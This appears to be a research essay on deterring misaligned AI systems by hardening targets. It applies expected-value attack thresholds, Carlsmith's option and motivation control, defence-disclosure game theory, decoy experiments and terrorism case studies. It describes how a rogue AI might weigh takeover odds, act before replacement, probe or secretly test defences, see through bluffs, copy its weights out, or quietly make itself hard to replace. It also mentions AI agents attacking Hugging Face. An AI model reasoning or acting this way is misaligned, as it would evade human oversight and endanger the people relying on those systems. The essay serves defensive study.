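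Improving the AI's alternative to attacking also helps. In the same example, suppose never attacking is worth 6 instead of 2. Without the upgrade, the AI still waits for its 15 per cent chance and then attacks. With the upgrade, it has no reason to attack at either time, since an attack is worth 5 now and 1 later. Preventing the attack therefore takes both the upgrade and the better alternative.

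An AI can lose its opportunity to attack for reasons unrelated to security. The philosopher Toby Ord has remarked that a model that knows its developer will replace it within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning, instead of waiting until it is certain to win. In the original example, the AI gives up a 5 per cent chance now for a 15 per cent chance later. If replacement would leave it with nothing, waiting makes sense only if it thinks it has at least a one in three chance of still being in use when the better opportunity comes. Companies that replace their models every few months may be giving a misaligned model a reason to act early, while its chances are still poor.

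An early attack could be good for humans if a weak system failed visibly before a strong one arrived. But a model would act on any chance of success, however small, only if it had nothing to lose by failing. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a misaligned model with a short period of service never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. In that scenario, a later, more capable model eventually takes over.

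The two predictions differ partly over what the model has to lose. A model that expects nothing after its replacement may gamble, but one that hopes for a successor with similar goals has a reason to keep quiet, since a failed attack might lead developers to change how they train the next model. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an early misaligned model is a good candidate for a deal if it is unlikely to take over or to create a successor that shares its goals and can take over. Such a model may have poor prospects without a deal, and humans could improve them without giving up much.

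### Carlsmith's account of an AI's options and motives

The formula reduces an AI's motives to a few numbers. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines those motives separately. He later developed the analysis in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, where he describes the decision as a choice between the AI's best "rogue option" and its best non-rogue option.

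In his example, an employee could steal 10 million dollars by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she succeeds, she will have to move abroad and live under a false name. R corresponds to her satisfaction with the non-rogue option, which is how much she likes her present job and salary. W corresponds to her ambition, which is how much she wants 10 million dollars as a fugitive. Her aversion to failure determines F, and it depends on whether failing means a rejected password or a prison sentence.

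Carlsmith's other factor is inhibition, or how much an agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing. Inhibition partly fits into c, because the attacker itself counts that dislike against attacking. An AI that strongly disliked deceiving people might leave a badly defended target alone, and the lack of attacks would then be misleading evidence that the defences had deterred it.

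An AI's gain also depends on what kind of success is available. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not one they had destroyed with nuclear weapons. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett goes further, saying that violent takeover has drawbacks of its own, which is one reason he worries about it less than many others in the field. In the formula, a damaging war could lower W, raise c, or both, and either change would raise the threshold.

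Carlsmith thinks that older arguments for expecting AI takeover often avoid these complications by assuming a superintelligence that can win very easily and in many ways. When success is nearly certain, aversion to failure hardly matters, and the AI can probably also find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate an attempt. On these assumptions, a system whose only task is to make one paperclip could conquer the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

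A small chance of failure can deter an AI that values refraining almost as much as a successful attack. If it values refraining at 99, success at 100 and failure at 0, it will attack only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Defences that reduced that chance from 99.9 to 98 per cent would deter it, even though they would almost certainly fail if it attacked. To deter an AI that would attack at any chance above 1 per cent, defences would have to be able to stop almost every attack. Denial is therefore most promising against AI systems that can already get most of what they want without attacking.

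It makes sense to work on both an AI's motives and its options. Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control, and compares the combination to how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Hardening targets is a form of option control. So is making the non-rogue option more attractive, which Carlsmith calls "rewarding cooperation" in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025).

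One objection is that an AI rarely has to choose between attacking and doing nothing. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects that an AI whose best option seemed to be harmless behaviour would look for plans that appear harmless but shift the situation in its favour. It might recommend a weaker security product or make itself difficult to replace. In the simple model, this AI counts as deterred even while its chance of success is growing. Defenders would have to look for quiet preparation as well as open attacks, and keep p below the threshold as the AI works to raise it.

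### Does an AI calculate in this way?

Carlsmith says he is assuming that the AI decides roughly by calculating expected value and that it estimates its own chances reasonably accurately. Either assumption could be wrong. An AI that misjudges its chances can attack a target that would defeat it, or avoid one that wouldn't. If the AI doesn't compare expected values at all, its threshold is at best a loose description of its behaviour.

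Carlsmith's conditions for deliberate power-seeking suggest several reasons an AI might not attack. It may be able to make plans but not act on them. It may abandon a plan halfway through when other priorities take over, or never think of attacking at all. It may also care only about results that come too soon for stolen power to help. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to break into other computers, even if using them would help.

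Some of these failures make an AI less dangerous but no easier to deter, because defences can only discourage an attacker that weighs its options. The Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, or whether they are coherent at all.

The best evidence that newer models calculate comes from Mikaelson and colleagues. They found that recent models were more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value, which made their choices more consistent. For several leading models, rewording a question or reversing the order of the options hardly changed the answer. Opus 5 was again an exception. Its valuation of the same gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together or separately.

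Some models also paid surprisingly little attention to what a gamble was about. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tended to treat a scenario as a set of numbers even when it involved legal or moral constraints. A model that responds to probabilities might be deterred by a defence that lowers its chance of success, but it may have few inhibitions when the odds and payoffs favour an attack.

But the researchers gave the models the probabilities and payoffs and asked them to choose between two options. An AI agent in the middle of a task would have to notice that it faced such a choice, estimate the numbers itself and act on the result. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to questions about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

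Some models in a study by Dhoot and colleagues had learnt to choose carefully from a menu of gambles. When asked to divide a budget freely, they often answered in the style of their training questions and put the whole budget on the gamble. Their caution had apparently depended on the menu. An AI might similarly weigh its chances sensibly when asked whether to attack a server, yet keep attacking one during a task because its training rewarded persistence. Better defences would not stop that AI from trying, though they could still keep it out.

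## Must the attacker see the defences and believe in them?

An attacker decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of its chance of success, which can be far from the true chance. The p in the attack threshold therefore covers two numbers, this estimate and the true chance, which determines how often the attacker succeeds if it attacks.

Criminologists draw the same distinction for punishment. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler reports that people often greatly misjudge their risk of getting caught, and that they act mostly on their estimate rather than the actual risk. He cites research from 1982 on a well-publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, but returned to their old level once drivers realised the police were still unlikely to catch them. Tyler thinks legal systems rely heavily on ordinary people overestimating their risk. Defenders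 might lose that advantage against an AI that estimated its chances more accurately than drivers do.

### Four combinations of strength and belief

Suppose that an AI will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 per cent. Its actual chance would be 5 per cent against strong defences and 60 per cent against weak ones.

| Defences | AI's estimate | Deterrence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
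| Strong and believed | 5% | The AI refrains | Would stop 19 attacks in 20 |
| Strong but unseen | 60% | The AI attacks | Stop 19 attacks in 20 |
| Weak but believed to be strong | 5% | The AI refrains | Would stop 2 attacks in 5 |
| Weak and seen through | 60% | The AI attacks | Stop 2 attacks in 5 |

If the AI doesn't know that defences are strong, both sides are worse off. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure nothing and refraining 20. If the AI believes an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 5 per cent, it expects 60 from an attack that is worth only 5. Had it known, it would have refrained and got 20, and the defender would have avoided a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the defences are weak and the defender bluffs successfully, the AI refrains and gets 20 when an attack would have earned it 60 on average. A calculating AI therefore has good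 reason to look for accurate information about defences and to distrust claims that are easy to make, since a company with weak defences can issue the same press release as a company with strong ones.

Hidden defences can catch attackers that visible ones would only deter. Plain-clothes police officers catch pickpockets who would not have stolen in front of a uniformed officer, and a hidden alarm might expose a misaligned AI that would otherwise have concealed its misalignment. But a hidden defence doesn't discourage attempts, so the defender relies on it to stop every one. A bluff may discourage attempts, but it offers little protection once the AI stops believing it.

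### The dilemma of disclosure

In deterrence theory, a common way to make a threat believable is to commit resources to it. This makes sense for threats of punishment, where the attacker mainly doubts the defender's willingness to carry them out. With denial, the attacker doubts whether the defence works, and a large budget is poor evidence that it does. BioWatch, the American government's network of air samplers for detecting biological attacks, has cost a great deal over many years but added little to the country's defences, because its detection technology and data processing were poor. Its budget would have led only a poorly informed attacker to overrate it.

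Designs and test results are better evidence, but they also help an attacker look for a way round the defences. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to missile defences with decoys, manoeuvrable warheads and missiles that carried several warheads each. If a bank publishes a report on how hired testers failed to break into its payment system, a reader can learn which routes the testers tried and which they didn't think of.

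The defender also has to consider who will read the details of its defences. Publishing them might deter a hundred mediocre attackers but help one very good one. If the good one could do far more damage than all the others together, the defender may prefer secrecy and accept more attempts. The choice is awkward when the worry is a highly capable AI, because it would be best able to use the details. Other attackers may never read them, in which case publication would not affect those attackers.

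One partial solution is to reveal that a defence exists but not where it is, as with hidden trackers that only some cars carry.

### When secrecy pays

Game theorists have studied this choice mainly with terrorism in mind. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) models a defender who divides a limited budget among several sites and faces a strategic attacker. In the simplest version, protecting one site does not protect the others. In another, the defender can also spend money on intelligence or border controls that protect them all. If the attacker can see how well each site is protected and picks the best target, the defender generally does best to strengthen whichever site is currently the most attractive.

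That advice is harder to follow when only the defender knows where the weak points are, a problem Powell studies in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). Suppose a company discovers a flaw at one of its two data centres. Moving most of its guards there would reduce the damage from an attack on that centre, but it would also show the attacker where to look. Powell finds that the defender should usually allocate its resources as if it didn't know about the flaw, so that the attacker learns nothing from the allocation. This result assumes that extra spending does no more good at a vulnerable site than at a sounder one. If vulnerable sites are easier to improve, fixing them may be worth the risk of drawing attention to them.

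A software flaw that a small update removes probably belongs among these exceptions. But the update can reveal the flaw, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who haven't installed the new one.

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) reach a different conclusion about secrecy because they assume that the attacker sees how the defender has allocated its resources, while the defender doesn't know which locations the attacker most wants to hit. In their model, the defender prefers a public allocation to a secret one because visible protection influences where the attacker goes.

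*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that can tell the truth, say nothing or lie about its defences before the attacker decides. The defender should tell the truth unless it knows something about itself that the attacker doesn't, such as how well its spending works. In that case, secrecy or lying can be better. Private information held by the attacker doesn't change this, so in this model, people's uncertainty about a rogue AI's goals is not a reason to hide the defences.

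### How a bluff works in theory

A later paper, *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010), shows how long a bluff might last. The attacker has two chances to attack a target worth 20 to him, and pays a fixed cost each time he tries. In one set of examples, he thinks the defender is weak with 90 per cent probability and strong with 10 per cent. An attack on a weak defender has a one in three chance of success, so its expected value is about 6.7 before the cost of attacking. Against a strong defender the chance is one in five and the expected value is 4.

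If attacking costs only 2, the attacker attacks whatever the defender says. If it costs 8, he never attacks. The defender's statements can matter only between these extremes. At a cost of 6, a strong defender can announce what she bought but not how well it works, so she keeps her choice of defence secret to distinguish herself from weak defenders. A weak defender imitates her a third of the time. Given the attacker's starting beliefs, three-quarters of secretive defenders are weak, so attacking a secretive defender is worth 0.75 × 6.7 + 0.25 × 4, or almost exactly the cost of 6. He attacks 85 per cent of the time, so secrecy gives a weak defender only slight protection.

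Lying works better in an example where the attacker doesn't know what different defences cost the defender. An attack has a one in three chance of success against patrols, which makes it worth 6.7 on average, and a one in two chance against a newly built fence, which makes it worth 10. Most defenders find patrols cheaper and use them, but one in ten finds them expensive, so she builds the fence and announces patrols. The attacker can't tell these defenders apart, so attacking someone who announces patrols is worth 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10, or about 7. An attack costs 8, so the attacker stays away.

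He discovers the lie before his second opportunity, but by then the defender has added to the fence. An attack now has a 40 per cent chance of success and is worth 8, no more than it costs. Her bluff gave her time to build a real defence, and it worked because nine out of ten people who made the same claim were telling the truth.

Zhuang and colleagues found that secrecy and lying helped the defender in relatively few of their examples, although defenders often use both in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes full rationality, while real attackers may be easier to mislead. If so, a rogue AI that reasoned more like the model's attacker would be harder to bluff.

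### Warnings to intruders

Experiments on human intruders give some idea of what happens outside these models. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for people to break into. Once inside, some intruders saw a banner warning that unauthorised use was illegal, that the system was monitored and that evidence might go to the police. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another.

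Intruders who saw the banner made shorter visits, but they did not leave immediately or break in less often. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection, which were presumably more useful to the intruders.

CrimeSolutions, an American government website that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes such banners as "Ineffective" on the basis of this work and two other trials. In a 2015 trial by Wilson and colleagues, intruders broke into 660 computers a total of 2,942 times. On about half the computers, a banner told them that the system was "under continuous surveillance". The banner did not significantly affect whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or came back later. A 2017 trial by Testa and colleagues likewise found no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the computer or changed its file permissions.

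Some intruders in Testa's trial may not have read the warning banner. The computers rejected between 150 and 200 login attempts before letting anyone in. People usually make that many guesses with software, and a warning won't deter software that isn't written to look for one.

These trials are better evidence about punishment than about denial. A banner warns intruders that they may be detected, but they are already inside, and it doesn't make the computer harder to use. Anyone can also easily copy the warning.

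### Decoys, announced and unannounced

A decoy computer lowers an attacker's chance of success because effort spent on it achieves nothing. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated company network. Each tester had their own copy of the network with the same 50 real computers, and about half of the copies also contained 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. The researchers told some testers in each group that "there may be deception on the network" and told the others nothing.

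The analysis covered 123 people. Its results are averages per person, and include the number of successful break-ins that testers reported and the number of alerts from attacks that used EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows, against real computers.

| Group | People | Reported successes | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
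| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys significantly reduced both numbers. Testers who knew there might be deception generated the fewest alerts, so the warning didn't help them avoid the decoys. They aimed an average of 3.4 attacks at decoys, compared with 1.7 for testers who had not been warned, and first touched one after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one tester complained of wasting a lot of time on it. This is encouraging for defenders who want to announce a defence without revealing its location.

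The evidence that bluffing about decoys works is weaker. Testers who expected deception on a network without decoys reported fewer successes than those who did not expect it, but the researchers do not report that difference as significant. The two groups generated almost the same number of EternalBlue alerts.

An attacker can apparently run into a defence many times without realising it is there. Testers who met decoys without warning often seemed not to understand why their attacks failed. Their screens showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the testers kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools.

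*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception built into the computers themselves could also stop people from completing a data theft. But a tester whose job is to attack a network can't choose not to attack, and in the decoy experiment nothing bad happened to those who failed. Such experiments can show that decoys work as a defence and that beliefs change how people attack, but not that anyone would have refrained from attacking.

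### How an AI might learn about defences

An AI's training data probably contains a good deal about computer security, but only up to some date. The data for a model trained in the spring won't cover an upgrade made in the summer, and may describe a weakness that somebody has since repaired. Developers could add accurate descriptions of current defences to the training data, but an AI that understood who had chosen its data might suspect them of exaggerating.

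If a rogue AI can search the internet or its company's files, it can read recent audits. An audit by an outside firm with a reputation to protect should be more convincing than the company's own claims, though it only describes the system as it was when the auditors examined it. An AI that helps to write the company's security software may know about faults that no auditor has found. The company would then have little private information left to bluff with.

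The AI could also probe the defences. Probing is often more reliable than reading about them, but it may alert the defenders, and the AI may learn little from one failure. In Zhuang and colleagues' model, a failed attack lowers the attacker's belief that the defender is weak only from 90 to 88 per cent, because attacks on weak defenders often fail too. A probe is much more informative if strong and weak defences would respond to it very differently.

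A rogue AI may not need to touch the real target to find a weakness. Generous and colleagues point out that AI makes it cheap to try huge numbers of ideas when each one is also cheap to check. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers within minutes and for a few hundred dollars. Much of today's encryption depends on that problem being hard. An AI with its own copy of a security program could likewise search it for flaws without the defender seeing any failed attempts.

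### Why bluffing a good analyst is risky

In the model with the fence, a bluff works only if enough other defences are real. Suppose again that an AI has a 5 per cent chance against real defences and a 60 per cent chance against fake ones, and attacks if its chance is above 20 per cent. If it can't tell them apart but knows that a tenth are fake, it puts its chance against any one of them at 10.5 per cent and doesn't attack. Each company that bluffs raises that estimate for every site, and once more than about 27 per cent of the defences are fake, the AI will attack even sites where they are real.

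An AI that can tell real defences from fake ones attacks the fakes. If it runs as many copies, it could share what it learns with all of them, whereas a burglar who discovers that a camera is a dummy may tell no one. The AI might then doubt similar defences elsewhere. Bluffs are also likely to fail first against the most capable systems, against which real defences would matter most.

### Claims that an AI can check

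The disclosure dilemma is much less severe if an AI can check a claim for itself and the details don't help it attack. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, since a reader can verify each step without trusting whoever wrote it. Engineers have proved that some programs behave exactly as specified, and publishing such a proof does not create a flaw for an attacker to exploit. Cryptographers have a similar tradition. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

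Some physical limits are also easy for the AI to check with arithmetic, without trusting anyone's opinion of the security team. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries one megabit per second, copying them out takes about 93 days.

The AI still has to believe that the connection is that slow and that there is no other way out. Similarly, a proof about a program doesn't establish whether the computer is running that program, or whether an employee has left a password on a desk. Most encryption doesn't have a complete security proof, because nobody has shown that problems such as factoring have no fast solution. A capable AI might reasonably give itself some chance of finding one. Verifiable claims can remove some of the AI's doubts, but it still needs evidence about the machines and the people who run them.

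### The overconfident attacker

An AI may have all this evidence and still overestimate its chance of success. An AI that attacks only when it thinks its chance is at least 20 per cent will attack if it believes the chance is 30 per cent, even if the true chance is 5 per cent.

Stronger defences may deter an AI that overestimates its chance of success, depending on why it does so. If the AI always thinks its chance is six times what it really is, reducing the true chance from 5 to 2.5 per cent lowers its estimate from 30 to 15 per cent, and it refrains. But if it is confident of finding a flaw that everyone else has missed, making the known routes harder may not change its estimate.

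Overconfidence matters even if AI systems judge their chances correctly on average, because the systems that overestimate their chances are the ones that attack. Suppose 100 independent systems each have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if they attack. If ten of them overestimate that chance enough to attack once each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, however pessimistic the other ninety are.

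A single AI choosing among many plans has a similar problem. The plan that looks best is often one whose chances it has overestimated. A careful analyst would allow for this, but a clever, careless AI may just generate more plans, which gives it more chances to overestimate one. Defenders can leave a margin for such errors by pushing the true chance of success well below the level at which they expect the AI to attack. But they can't know how large the margin needs to be, so the defence still has to work against an AI that wrongly thinks it will win.

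## Has denial stopped people who do not fear punishment?

A suicide attacker is probably the closest human equivalent to an AI that is indifferent to punishment. The threat of prison or execution can't deter him from an attack that he expects to kill him. After 11 September 2001, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence was useless against such people, and the Bush administration said so in its 2002 National Security Strategy.

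But a bomber who is ready to die usually wants his death to achieve something. If a guard stops him at the gate, he loses his life or his freedom and his cause gains little. Defences can therefore still affect his decision if he or the people who send him would rather save him for a more promising attack.

### The bomber and the people behind him

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, dispute the claim that terrorists cannot be deterred. They define motivation as how much terrorists value their political goals over other things, such as life, liberty and property. Threatening the lives of strongly motivated terrorists has little effect, though threatening their cause may have more. They also acknowledge an obvious objection to denial, that people who want something badly enough will accept even a small chance of getting it.

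Part of Trager and Zagorcheva's answer is that a large attack takes a long time to prepare. Somebody has to raise money, obtain visas, recruit people and choose a target, and nobody knows at the start whether the plan will get through these steps. They think that people who would die if success were certain may be unwilling to begin a process that might never help their cause.

Suppose a plot has five stages, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. The whole plot has about a 17 per cent chance of success at the outset, rising to 70 per cent when only the last stage remains. A volunteer who is willing to die only if the plot has at least an even chance of success would go through with the last stage, but the odds at the outset are too low for him. He can still begin, however, and drop out later. Long odds at the start deter him only if beginning already means giving up something, such as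 years of his life or the group's money, or risking that the police will discover everyone involved.

A suicide bomber also depends on other people, many of whom are not prepared to die. Goldman (2015), in *Navigating Deterrence*, notes that financiers often have legitimate businesses and care about their reputations, which may make them easier to deter than suicide bombers. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, considers breaking terrorism down by role and by stage of preparation one of the main advances in two decades of research on deterring it. But deterring a financier mostly means threatening to punish him, so the government still has to find him. Denial has a smaller effect on him, which is to make him doubt that his money will achieve anything.

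Planners may be more sensitive to defences than the bombers they send. Terrorists preparing an attack tend to avoid even small risks such as speeding, because a traffic stop could expose the plot. Random police checks can therefore discourage them without protecting any particular building very well.

Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work to some degree against every kind of terrorist group. They see some evidence for this in the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, since the attackers apparently chose Africa partly because American buildings elsewhere were better protected. If terrorists can't reach the most valuable targets, they have less power to coerce a government and less reason to use terrorism. That may be true in the long run, but the bombings killed more than 200 people, and al-Qaeda had not given up despite the stronger defences elsewhere.

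### The Brooklyn Bridge plot

Iyman Faris, a lorry driver from Ohio, is one of the few plotters whose doubts about a target are on record. They appear in the statement of facts he accepted when he pleaded guilty in 2003 to supporting al-Qaeda. In 2002, a senior al-Qaeda planner, whom American officials identified as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, asked him to find gas cutters that could sever the suspension cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. Faris researched the bridge and the cutters, but reported in coded messages that he had failed to get the equipment. Late that year he went to look at the bridge and concluded that its security and structure made the plan unlikely to succeed. Early in 2003 he sent a message that "the weather is too hot".

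Faris behaved much as the theory of deterrence by denial predicts. He inspected the target, judged the attack less likely to succeed than he had thought, and told his superiors. Nobody had to identify or threaten him for this to happen.

The record does not prove that security stopped the plot, though. Faris also mentioned the bridge's structure, and its cables, which are nearly 40 centimetres thick, date from the 1870s and were not designed to stop terrorists. He also lacked the tools. Nor does the statement show that his superiors cancelled the plan because of his message. In March 2003, Pakistani agents captured Mohammed and the FBI began questioning Faris, so the plot would probably have collapsed anyway.

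Faris's own account is also open to some doubt, because he gave it to investigators and later tried to withdraw his plea, which the judge refused to allow. Al-Qaeda had asked him to cut some cables, not to carry out a suicide attack, and he may have been as afraid of prison as anyone else. The case is decent evidence that a plotter can take defences into account, but weak evidence about people who do not fear punishment.

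### When hardening changes the tactic

Hardening may also lead a group to start using suicide attackers. *Hard Targets* (Berman and Laitin 2005) models a group that can choose between suicide attacks and ordinary attacks. An ordinary attacker has some chance of escaping, but the police may catch him and learn who sent him. In a suicide attack, the group loses a committed member, but he doesn't survive to identify the others.

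For illustration, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the group, capture is worth nothing because it exposes everyone, and losing a member subtracts 30. If the police catch 10 per cent of ordinary attackers, an ordinary attack is worth 90 on average and a suicide attack is worth 70, so the group chooses ordinary attacks. If better policing raises the capture rate to 80 per cent, an ordinary attack is worth only 20 on average, so the group switches to suicide attacks, which are still worth 70.

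The result depends on Berman and Laitin's definition of a hard target as one where an attacker who hits it is unlikely to escape. In their model, the risk of capture does not affect suicide attacks. If guards also stopped four out of five bombers before they reached the target, a suicide attack would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 30, or −10. The group would then do best with the ordinary attack worth 20, and would refrain from attacking if it had an alternative worth more than that. Hardening that only makes escape difficult is therefore much more likely to encourage suicide attacks than hardening that makes the attack itself fail.

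The evidence from Israel fits the model fairly well. Between September 2000 and July 2003, the Israeli army recorded 17,405 attacks in the West Bank and Gaza, where settlers and soldiers used exposed roads and an attacker could easily disappear into a nearby town. Suicide attacks there killed 8 people. Inside Israel, where an attacker had to get past checkpoints and then get home, the army recorded 730 attacks, but suicide attacks killed 401 people.

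These are raw counts, and they don't show how much of the difference is due to hardening. The attacks include stone-throwing, and deaths depend on how crowded a place is as well as how many bombers go there. A group might also have political reasons to send bombers to Israeli cities, however well guarded the cities were.

Berman and Laitin also compare countries, and estimate that doubling a country's income per head lowers its probability of civil war by 8 to 10 percentage points but does not significantly change the number of suicide attacks. They think this is because richer states have stronger armies, which make guerrilla warfare very difficult but leave suicide attacks possible. Income is a rather crude measure of hardening, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

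In *Suicide attacks and hard targets*, Piazza (2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale, using between 22,000 and 170,000 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016. Groups used suicide attacks more often against hard targets and succeeded with them more often. According to the University of Arkansas' summary of the article, *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* (2020), Piazza still considers hardening a reasonable response to terrorism but thinks it may lead militants to adopt more extreme and deadly methods.

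Piazza's data record how people attacked, but they leave out any group that gave up after seeing a checkpoint. Suppose hardening reduced ordinary attacks on a set of targets from 90 to 30 and increased suicide attacks from 10 to 20. The proportion of suicide attacks would rise from 10 to 40 per cent, even though the total number of attacks had halved. Whether that was an improvement would depend on how many people each kind of attack killed.

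Berman and Laitin note that some groups facing a strong state, such as the Basque group ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, did not turn to suicide attacks. They think it is fairly easy to find willing attackers but harder to find reliable ones, along with planners and suppliers who won't betray them. Religious groups that run schools and clinics have an advantage because they can demand that members make sacrifices that prove their commitment. Suicide attacks made up 43 per cent of the recorded attacks by Hamas, which provided such services, but only 12 per cent of those by Fatah. Palestinian Islamic Jihad fits this pattern less well, since its figure was also 43 per cent although it provided few services, if any. In a later paper, Berman and Laitin again found that radical religious groups were deadlier and chose suicide attacks more often when they provided local services.

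### Foiled attacks and attacks never tried

Between September 2000 and April 2003, Palestinian groups attempted 189 suicide attacks, according to Israeli army figures that Berman and Laitin cite. In 77 of these, somebody stopped the attacker before he could set off his bomb, presumably because an informant or a defector had warned the Israelis. Stopping 41 per cent of the attacks is a considerable success for defence, but it is not deterrence, because the groups had sent these bombers anyway. A new volunteer who knew the figures would have put his chance of detonating the bomb at about 59 per cent, and he would probably have been willing to go ahead at much lower odds.

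During the same conflict, Israeli restaurants and bars posted guards at their doors, bus stations restricted entry, and the government began building a barrier in and around the West Bank. Some bombers blew themselves up at checkpoints or outside the buildings they had meant to enter. Suicide bombings later became much rarer, but it is hard to tell how much the guards and the barrier contributed. The army had also moved back into Palestinian cities in 2002 and arrested or killed many organisers, and in 2005 the main Palestinian groups agreed to a truce.

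The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari told the US House of Representatives that suicide attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon fell sharply after 1985. In his view, Israeli countermeasures prevented most of the attacks, and the organisers gave up the tactic because it was bringing no results. If he is right, this was deterrence by denial. However, Israel also withdrew from most of Lebanon in 1985, which left fewer soldiers to attack and perhaps less reason to attack them.

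A fall in successful attacks can have several causes. Suppose successful bombings drop from 50 a year to 20. If groups still attempt 50 and guards stop 30 of them, the guards have protected people without deterring anyone. If groups attempt only 20 and all of them succeed, the guards may have deterred the rest, but the cause could just as easily be arrests or a shortage of explosives. The police can't count the people who considered an attack and decided against it.

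Fewer attempts may also be a bad sign. Trager and Zagorcheva warn of "temporary deterrence", in which a group stops attacking for a while to prepare a larger attack. They suggest this may help explain why terrorist attacks in the 1990s became less frequent but killed more people each time. They don't expect groups to wait very long, because long preparations give the police more time to discover them.

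The attackers' own discussions would be better evidence than any count of attacks, because people abandon plots for many reasons. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, has said that al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack in New York because it wasn't impressive enough. If no record of that decision had survived, people might well have credited New York's police with preventing the attack.

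Attacks that defences failed to deter are much easier to find. In 2008 four gunmen attacked the American consulate in Istanbul, one of the best protected buildings in Turkey, and three of them died outside the entrance. The attack made news around the world, which may have been much of its purpose. Al-Qaeda also kept plotting against airliners after airports had tightened their screening. If a group values the publicity from a failed attempt, it loses less by failing, and its attack threshold is lower than the defender might assume.

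### Recruits, helpers and reputation

An AI that runs as many copies could replace lost attackers much more easily than a terrorist group can. In the example with invented numbers, a suicide attack counted as a loss of 30 for the group because committed members are scarce. If an AI can replace a copy within minutes, it loses almost nothing when a copy is deleted, and it has little reason to care whether the copy escapes. Defences that only find and delete an intruder after it has copied the files would do little to deter the AI. Defences that kept the intruder from reaching the files could still deter it, provided that a failed attempt used up something else the AI valued or made its position worse.

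Human groups are also vulnerable to betrayal. Berman and Laitin assume that anyone involved in an attack can ruin it with a phone call, and that the reward for doing so grows with the damage the attack would cause. An AI's copies might have no use for such a reward if they all shared the same goal. But copies do not always act alike. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. And if an AI needs a person to rent a building or collect a parcel, that person might call the police.

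A terrorist group has to keep its supporters as well. After a series of failures, donors may stop paying and recruits may join a rival. A rogue AI that runs on stolen computing power may have no supporters to lose, so failure would not weaken it in this way. But it would probably not want the publicity that the gunmen in Istanbul got. If it depends on staying unnoticed, news of a failed attack could lead people to search for its other copies. That gives it a reason to avoid well-defended targets, which some terrorists do not have.

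## Do hardened targets prevent attacks or move them?

Hardening one target may shift attacks to another target, time or method, which is called displacement. *Step 12*, a crime prevention guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms. When a car park installs cameras, thieves may go to a different car park, come at a different hour, steal from lorries instead of cars, wear hoods, or burgle houses instead.

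Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt housing estate in northern England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

In the formula for the attack threshold, displacement is part of R, the value of refraining, because an attacker that leaves one target alone may still gain something from another. Suppose an AI wants computing time and has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each of two companies. Success is worth 100 at the larger company and 60 at the smaller one, so it attacks the larger. If the larger company reduces the AI's chance to 10 per cent, an attack there is worth 10 on average and an attack on the smaller company is still worth 30, so the AI attacks the smaller company instead. The larger company has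 deterred an attack on itself without reducing the number of attacks. Finding out whether hardening prevents attacks therefore requires counting them at the other targets too.

### Metal detectors in airports

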